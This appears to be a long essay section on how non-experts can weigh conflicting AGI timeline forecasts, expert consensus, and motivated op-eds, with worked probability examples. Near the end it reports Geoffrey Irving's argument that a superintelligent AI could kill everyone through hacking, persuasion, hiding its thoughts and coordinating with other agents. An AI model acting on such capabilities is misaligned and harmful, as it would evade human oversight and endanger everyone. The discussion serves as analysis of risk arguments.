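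Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose the friend who got $43 added up the bill correctly and the other counted the dessert twice. If both must move to the middle, it no longer matters that she reasoned well and he didn't. The usual reply is that she can't tell she was right from how confident she feels, because her companion felt just as confident. Critics also point out that philosophers disagree about whether people should always move towards their peers, so anyone who follows that rule should partly give it up.

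Even people who favor compromise make an exception for obviously absurd answers, such as a $450 share of a $90 bill. Experts who expect AGI in 2028 and experts who say "never" may see each other's forecasts this way. An outsider can't rely on either reaction, because she doesn't know of a fact that rules out either forecast the way the $90 total rules out a $450 share.

Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 a probability of about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If they are peers, Christensen's side would have both move towards a probability between 30% and 40%. Kelly's side would let whichever of them has assessed the evidence correctly stay roughly where he is and have the other move, but nobody knows which of them is correct. An outsider who can't assess the evidence has no estimate of her own to defend. Both sides should therefore advise her to choose a probability between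 the two estimates, unless one of Goldman's tests gives her a reason to trust one man over the other.

An outsider should average experts' probabilities rather than their dates. Suppose Maya trusts two experts equally, and one gives AGI an 80% chance by 2035 while the other says it will never come. No date lies halfway between 2035 and never, but she can average 80% and 0% to get a 40% chance by 2035. With that estimate, she is treating both experts as too confident, which is reasonable because at least one of them must be.

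Kelly's view is more useful to an outsider who has followed part of an argument. Someone who understands why Guerzhoy rejects the proof by van Rooij and colleagues can form her own judgment of that proof, and she doesn't have to give it up because a professor disagrees. But rejecting one argument that human-level AI will never come doesn't qualify her to judge whether it will come in 2030 or 2060.

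### When consensus is good evidence

Goldman's analysis also shows when a consensus deserves trust. Its members must be fairly reliable, and at least some must have reached their view in a way that could have led them to disagree. Climate science meets both conditions well. Physicists, oceanographers and people who study ancient ice have different evidence for the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature, and rival teams build their own models. In 2020 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 model projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, against what had happened since. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, and 14 were once the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences.

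AGI forecasting has very little of this. Sarma and colleagues say it looks more like climate projection in its early days. Ajeya Cotra published one of the most influential models in 2020. It estimates when laboratories will be able to afford as much computing power as AGI might need, based partly on comparisons with the human brain, and its median estimate was about 2050. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of many thousands, and modest changes to the biological assumptions can move the forecast by decades. Other researchers have criticised the model, but no independent team has systematically tried to reproduce its results.

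Outsiders have no robust expert consensus to rely on, and Karnofsky asks why in *AI Timelines*. One plausible reason is that few people study AGI dates full time, and those who do can't test their methods on past cases. The lack of consensus isn't evidence that human-level AI will never come, since people would also disagree if it were going to arrive in 2031.

Experts do agree that AGI looks nearer than it used to. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, all five groups of forecasters it examined had moved their estimates earlier in recent years. Sarma and colleagues think the shift is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved the same way. But the people behind all three had watched the same chatbots improve and could read one another's forecasts, so the three shifts are weaker evidence than three independent ones would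 be. They may all have responded correctly to good evidence, but an outsider should count that evidence only once.

80,000 Hours concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, and that none of the forecasts is reliable enough to rule it in or out. An outsider therefore has good reason to doubt anyone who is certain either way.

### The questions that divide experts

Giving people the same information wouldn't end the dispute. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often disagree sharply about timelines. They trace the disagreement to three questions:

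| Question | Main answers | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: can present methods reach AGI? | Larger models with small improvements will be enough; or something essential is missing, such as causal reasoning | Whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle truly unfamiliar tasks |
| Diffusion: how fast would AGI change the economy? | Quickly, because it would help firms adopt it; or slowly, because of regulation, robotics and office habits | Perhaps nothing until much more capable systems exist |
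| Takeoff: how fast would AI improve after reaching human level? | Within weeks or months; over several years; or over a decade or more | How much AI research is done by AI |

An outsider can use these questions to find out what two experts disagree about. If they agree about what AI will be able to do and disagree only about how its use will spread, she needs an opinion about how firms adopt technology, and an AI researcher's credentials are little help with that.

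Some evidence has arrived since Sarma and colleagues wrote their review. One version of the "something is missing" answer is that current systems can't make the creative leaps needed to invent better ones, so people will have to make them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against this, though less than a similar leap would in a subject without automatic checking. On the takeoff question, Sarma and colleagues had warned that automating more research might only keep progress at its old pace, as further advances got harder. In its report on Anthropic, METR measured how fast the models improved, as well as how much work AI did, and found that progress had sped up. But its data covered one company and a short period.

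More data may not settle every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AGI forecasting may resemble a science in its earliest stage, when researchers haven't yet agreed on what counts as evidence. One expert might see a high test score as a step towards AGI while another sees it as proof that the test was poor, so each new result could make both more confident in their opposing views.

### Attempts to make forecasters agree

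The XPT was partly a test of whether discussion would bring forecasters closer to agreement. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group of either superforecasters or experts, then worked in teams that mixed the two, and finally saw another team's arguments. For questions that wouldn't resolve for decades, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would answer.

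*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters and experts disagreed on most questions, and most of all on those about AI. The superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. These ranges overlap for more than sixty years, so the two groups disagreed less about what was possible than the 14-year gap between their dates suggests. The forecasts are old, since they were made in October 2022, just before ChatGPT.

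The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group. It brought together eleven people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for the questions that divided them. Each side moved towards the other, as Christensen would advise, but they remained far apart. The worried group's median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

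This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that experts would agree if they talked for longer, because these participants had plenty of time and many had excellent records. Either they didn't regard one another as peers, or they thought, as Kelly does, that someone who has read the evidence correctly can keep their view when peers disagree. An outsider shouldn't wait for them to agree before forming a view.

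### Acting before the dispute ends

Sarma and colleagues reach the same conclusion about governments, advising officials to treat AGI forecasts as military planners treat possible wars. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would matter a great deal. Governments would likewise do better to prepare for a range of futures than to try to determine which date is right.

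Some preparations are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring government staff who understand AI and building the capacity to test new models. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond to what models can do in the laboratory, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, though governments should set up the programs in advance. Officials should also decide early which observations would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research.

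They also warn against planning only for early dates. Rushed regulation can protect big companies from smaller rivals and prevent useful inventions that nobody will ever count. Even an unlikely disaster can seem to justify almost any expense if it is vivid.

The main difficulty with this advice is that money spent on one future isn't available for another. Sarma and colleagues admit that if AGI comes within a few years, most of their proposals won't be ready in time. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should give extra weight to early dates because their work can achieve more if AGI is near. An early arrival is easier to plan for because less will have changed by then, and the commenter thinks it is also more dangerous.

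In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US goes further and argues that most changes in forecasts don't matter to anyone with a strong plan. Her group wants an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models until it is safe to continue, whatever the date of AGI. But the tradeoffs of a pause do depend on the date. Pausing now might prevent a disaster if dangerous AI is two years away, but if it is fifty years away, the same pause would give up decades of useful products for much less protection.

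Suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects. The first helps only if AGI arrives before 2031, and the second helps only if AGI arrives later or never. If the first helps, it does three times as much good as the second would in its own case. If the foundation gives AGI before 2031 a 30% chance, the first project has an expected value of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the second 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the foundation should fund the first, even though it thinks AGI will probably arrive later or never. At 20%, the expected values are 0.6 and 0.8, so it should fund the second. Experts disagree by far more than ten percentage points, so the foundation has to decide whom to believe before it can choose.

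## How much should an opinion piece on AGI count?

People mostly learn what experts think about AGI from newspaper columns, magazine essays and blog posts, and few read surveys of AI researchers. Somebody chose to write each of these pieces, and usually an editor chose to publish it, so even an honest, well-argued piece can give readers a misleading idea of what most experts believe.

### How a piece reaches print

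The New York Times started its modern op-ed page in September 1970 so that outside experts could debate public questions. Writing op-eds has since become an industry, according to *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). In 2015, scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published 944 op-eds. Think tanks employ people to edit op-eds and place them in newspapers. A chief executive or politician can also pay a ghost-writer, sometimes a former opinion editor, $5,000 to $25,000 for a piece, so the named author may not have written it.

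Most big newspapers publish only two or three op-eds a day. Editors tend to want a clear claim, a recognisable author and a link to the week's news. A researcher who gives AGI a 35% chance by 2040, with wide margins of error, has little to offer them. People who are sure that AGI is imminent, or sure that it is a fantasy, are also more likely to write one.

In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His warning set off weeks of debate. The science writer Philip Ball points out in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that others had made the same claims for years, including Nick Bostrom in a 2014 book. A reader who became more worried because of the coverage was therefore mostly reacting to the news of one man's departure rather than to a new argument. Ball also quotes the linguist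 Emily Bender's complaint that journalists believe people in the industry too readily and put critics in a "sceptics box".

Publications also select pieces that fit their politics. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes how several left-leaning American magazines, including The Nation and The New Republic, have settled on the view that language models only predict words. Someone who reads all of them will see the same conclusion repeatedly, but the articles are not independent opinions.

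### Public predictions and surveyed ones

A 1973 poll by the AI researcher Donald Michie suggests how much this selection can matter. He asked 63 experts working in or around AI when computers would reach adult human level. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* lists their answers: nobody chose 5 years, one person chose 10 years, 16 people chose 20 years, 20 people chose 50 years, and 26 people chose more than 50 years. So 73% expected to wait at least 50 years, while the best-known predictions at the time came from optimists such as Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky.

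Suppose only the 17 people who answered 20 years or less had written articles about it. Readers would have concluded that all AI experts expected human-level machines by 1993, although nearly three-quarters of the field disagreed.

The database of public predictions that Armstrong and Sotala used counts Michie's whole survey as one prediction, and apparently includes it a second time by accident. It contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980, according to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the survey with six early public statements and finds that the surveyed researchers were more pessimistic. This is thin evidence, and Michie seems to have offered no answer between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected to wait 30 had to pick an answer at least ten years off. But the difference is in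 the direction we would expect if optimists were more likely to publish.

Fame doesn't identify the better forecasters either. In Philip Tetlock's 20-year study of political experts, those in most demand from the media were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues, and their forecasts were slightly worse. A likely reason is that hedgehogs, with their one big idea, give better interviews than foxes, whose many qualifications make them harder to quote. The difference in accuracy was too small to justify believing the opposite of whatever a famous AI researcher says, but it is a reason not to treat frequent television appearances as a sign of accuracy.

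### How far op-eds move their readers

Coppock and colleagues tested whether op-eds change minds. They recruited 3,571 members of the public through a website for small paid jobs, and 2,181 people they classed as elites, such as journalists, congressional staff, academics and bankers. They randomly assigned each person to read one real op-ed or nothing, then asked everyone the same questions about policy. The op-eds were all by libertarians, on subjects such as a flat tax and the Amtrak railway.

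Each op-ed moved the public towards its author's view, by between 0.43 and 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. If we count people as agreeing with the author when their answers are more favorable than those of half the people who read no op-ed, an op-ed raised agreement among the public from 50% to about 70%. Averaged over several questions per topic, the shift was 0.52 standard deviations for the public and 0.28 for the elites, according to *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the study. About half of the effect remained after ten days. The researchers questioned the public again after 30 days and found hardly any further decline. They suggest that an op-ed makes certain thoughts come to mind easily, which soon wears off, but also gives readers information that they keep.

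One of the op-eds defended scientists who doubt that climate change is an emergency. It moved readers towards calling climate change "not a problem", which contradicts the view of most climate scientists. Feeling persuaded by a piece on AGI is therefore very weak evidence that the piece is right, because a competent piece on the other side would probably have persuaded the same reader.

The effects are probably smaller in ordinary life. People skip articles that look boring or disagreeable, and newspapers often print opposing pieces side by side, but participants in the experiment saw only one side. Even a successful op-ed reaches about 0.2% of American adults. If it changes the minds of a tenth of them, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points. But someone who has just read the piece is one of those readers, and should allow for an effect closer to the one in the experiment.

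### Who gains from which forecast

AI companies need investors to believe that their products will soon be worth far more. Barfield (2025) points out in *Startups and academics clash* that forecasts of imminent AGI help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computers and electricity. Such forecasts also help a company that is about to sell shares, as Anthropic did this November. In a leaked agreement cited by Hanna and Bender, Microsoft and OpenAI even defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

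Frightening forecasts may serve the same purpose as hopeful ones. The German AI researcher Kristian Kersting told Barfield that companies present their technology as so dangerous that only they can be trusted with it, which makes everyone else dependent on them. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, likewise thinks that apocalyptic ideas serve the industry's need for capital. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested a more innocent explanation to Barfield for the gap between companies and universities, which is that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies using them. Their forecasts would then be sincere, but they still wouldn't represent the view of AI researchers in general.

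Academics have reputations and grants to protect. John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says it was a marketing term from the start, chosen partly to appeal to the funder. Sceptical academics have reputations at stake too, since a professor who has argued for ten years that language models understand nothing would find it embarrassing to change her mind.

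Writers on both sides have books to sell. Hanna and Bender end their essay by recommending their own book, *The AI Con*. The journalist Robert Wright discussed his warning that dystopia is likely within eight years in an interview released the day his book *The God Test* came out (Shapira, in *AI Dystopia Is Just 8 Years Away*). In *The death of humanity*, published in Fortune, Messer (2026) dismisses predictions of human extinction with the line "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something". He himself promises "the most magical age in human history", so readers could ask whether he is selling something too.

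Political aims are just as common. Townhall, a conservative site, complained that two of the three reporters behind a TIME cover story on AI were affiliated with a journalism fellowship whose backers also fund AI safety campaigns, and that TIME reportedly hadn't told its readers (*The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover*, 2026). Townhall opposes new regulation, so it has an interest in discrediting people who call for it, but it accepts that the reporters' concerns may be justified. On the left, the journalist Singal thinks Bender and Hanna let their moral outrage about AI affect their judgment of how useful it is (*A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*).

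Demis Hassabis acknowledged using some urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take AGI more seriously, according to Tom's Guide. He may still believe every date he has given. But a listener should pay attention to his numbers and reasons and ignore his tone, which he chose partly for its effect.

### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

When Hassabis says that AGI is two or three years away and gives no reason, he is asking people to trust him. A motive then matters a great deal, because it makes him more likely to say this even if it isn't true. When someone gives an argument, readers can check its premises and steps regardless of who wrote it. Guerzhoy found the flaw in the proof that human-level AI is infeasible by examining its second step, without needing to know what its authors hoped to gain.

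In the op-ed experiment, for example, the Cato Institute paid the participants, employed two of the three researchers, and had its own scholars write four of the five op-eds. Cato publishes 944 op-eds a year, so it had an interest in finding that they work. Readers should have been suspicious if the researchers had simply announced this finding, but they registered most of their analyses in advance, had permission to publish whatever they found, and made the data public. *Errata* recalculates the numbers it corrects from those data, and none of its ten corrections changes a conclusion.

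Most arguments about AGI mix evidence that anyone can look up with judgments that readers have to take on trust, such as how much a test score matters. An author's interests are a reason to rely less on those judgments, but not a reason to believe the opposite. Nearly everyone who writes about AGI gains something from it, so a reader who ignored all interested authors would have almost nobody left to read.

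### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of AGI can affect whether anyone builds it. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped motivate the Stargate data-center project and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later dropped. Pessimism can affect progress too. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a gloomy report on AI for Britain's research council, and British funding for the field fell sharply, which made slow progress there more likely.

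Suppose investors will pay for a huge new data center only if they think AGI has a good chance of arriving by 2032. The chance is 30% if the data center is built and 10% if it isn't. If a trusted forecaster announces 30%, they invest and her forecast is correct. If she announces 10%, they don't invest, and that forecast is correct too. She can't use her forecasting skill to choose between the two numbers, because whichever she announces becomes correct.

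A warning can make the event it predicts less likely. Suppose a government will pause AI development if a trusted forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2032 above 40%. The chance is 50% without a pause and 10% with one. If she announces a number above 40%, the government pauses and the chance falls to 10%. If she announces 40% or less, it does not pause and the chance stays at 50%. No single number she publishes can be right, but she can avoid the problem by giving both forecasts, 50% without a pause and 10% with one.

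Company leaders have the most power to make their own forecasts come true, because they decide how much to spend. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that institutions that forecast AGI be independent of the organisations whose future they predict.

### How far a piece should move a reader

A likelihood ratio shows how much an author's opinion should count. Suppose Hana gives a 30% chance to the claim that human-level AI will come soon, by some agreed date. She then reads an essay in favor of the claim by someone who has been saying so for years and works for an AI company. She thinks there was a 95% chance that he would write it if the claim is true, and a 90% chance if it is false. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Multiplying her odds of 3:7 by this ratio raises her probability to only about 31%.

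Now suppose she reads an essay by someone who used to argue that AGI was far away but has changed sides, as Dwarkesh Patel did this year. If she thinks such a change was three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, her odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of about 56%.

All of these inputs are illustrative, and a ratio of 3 is generous because people also change sides for other reasons, such as a new job or new friends. Hana should also ask how she came to hear of this author, since editors look for conversions because they make good stories. Suppose 100 commentators had all argued that AGI was far away, and each has a 3% chance of changing sides this year if the claim is true and a 1% chance if it is false. The chance that at least one of them changes sides is then 95% if the claim is true and 63% if it is false. If Hana was already following one particular author, the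 ratio is still 3. If she only learned that somebody had converted, it is about 1.5, and her probability rises to only 39%.

These ratios cover only the fact that the author holds the opinion. If the essay also contains evidence that is new to Hana, such as a test result, she should weigh that separately. But if that result is what changed the author's mind, she should count it only once.

### Five questions for three pieces

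A reader can ask the same questions of any opinion piece on AGI:

- What does the author claim?
- By when?
- On what evidence?
- What would refute the claim?
- Would the piece be as persuasive under another name?

Three recent pieces by well-known authors are useful examples. Hanna and Bender published *The Myth of AGI* in June 2025. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* for TIME in October 2026. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published a blog post, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, in November 2026.

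None of these pieces gives a date for AGI, and it would be wrong to classify them as predicting "never", "soon" and "late". Hanna and Bender claim that the term doesn't refer to any particular imminent technology, and that executives use it to attract money and avoid accountability. Neither claim implies that human-level AI is impossible. Irving claims that there is about a 50% chance that everyone will die because of smarter-than-human AI, and that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. Those years are a deadline for acting, and the AI could arrive later. His estimate implies at least the same chance that someone eventually builds such AI, since it can't kill anybody otherwise. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society.

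Hanna and Bender's evidence is mostly quotations from powerful people. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, admitted that he had no short definition of AGI, and former Google CEO Eric Schmidt said it would solve climate change. The quotations support their claim that people use the term loosely and promise too much. Hanna and Bender offer much less evidence about what machines can do. They describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words, and doubt that such a program could do science autonomously. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 has weakened that part of their essay, although Alpöge guided the work.

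Irving's 50% comes from his own judgment after almost a decade of working on AI safety, and he says he isn't claiming precision. According to Glavred, a Ukrainian news site, he had earlier put the risk between 10% and 90%, and later decided that the honest thing was to take the middle. The result depends on the endpoints of the range. If he had started from 1% to 90%, the midpoint would have been about 45%. Averaging the odds instead, by multiplying 1:99 by 9:1 and taking the square root, would have given 23%. Both methods give 50% for his range only because 10% and 90% are equally far from 50%.

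He also argues that a superintelligent system would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other AI agents, and that companies already train for very similar abilities (*Media Monitor* (2026)). Testers can measure all four, so this argument gives readers more to evaluate than the 50% figure does.

Kapoor and colleagues have the most direct evidence, but only for their claim that AI does far better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. They had AI agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The reviewers could have accepted them, so the test could have counted against the claim. They have weaker evidence that institutions will slow AI's effects. Their example is clinical trials, which would still take years even if AI discovered new drugs quickly. Their post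 also charts opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles seriously. Almost anyone would say they do both, so the chart makes the post's position look better than the evidence alone does.

They also make it easiest to find out if they are wrong, because they plan to repeat the research test regularly with better models. If reviewers start to accept the papers, the gap they describe is closing. Hanna and Bender's claim that AGI isn't imminent would be wrong if a system soon met a strict definition of AGI, but their claim about executives' motives could still be true. Irving's 50% forecast is the hardest to test, because humanity's survival would be only weak evidence against it, and nobody could check it if humanity died out. His claim that the main disagreements will last until it is too late could be disproved sooner, if researchers settled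 one of them.

Asking whether a claim would be as convincing under another name shows which parts of each piece rest on trust in the writer. Irving's 50% would be worth almost nothing from an unknown writer, but his argument about the four skills would be just as good. Hanna and Bender's complaint about definitions clearly doesn't depend on who makes it, since Sam Altman, whose interests are quite different from theirs, has made it too. The reviewers' verdict on the AI-written papers would matter whoever organised the test, as long as outsiders could see the papers.

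The authors all have something to gain. Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, which works on making superintelligence safe. Kapoor and colleagues were announcing a new non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, so it would be awkward for them to conclude that bottlenecks hardly matter. People also start organisations because of what they already believe. In either case, these authors would probably have written much the same pieces whether AGI was five years away or fifty, so the fact that they hold these opinions should barely change a reader's estimate of the date.

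### Five experts out of five

In 2023 The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, asked five experts whether AI would ever reach AGI, which it described as the ability to tackle any intellectual task a human can. All five said yes, but a panel that small can easily be unanimous even when experts in general are not. If a share p of all experts would say yes, the chance that five picked at random would all say yes is p⁵. That chance is about 50% if p is 87%, and still about 5% if p is only 55%.

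The real panel was weaker evidence than this, because editors chose its members. An editor who wanted five doubters in 2023 could easily have found them, perhaps including Hanna and Bender. The question was also only whether AGI would "ever" arrive, so someone who expected it in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2300 would both have said yes.
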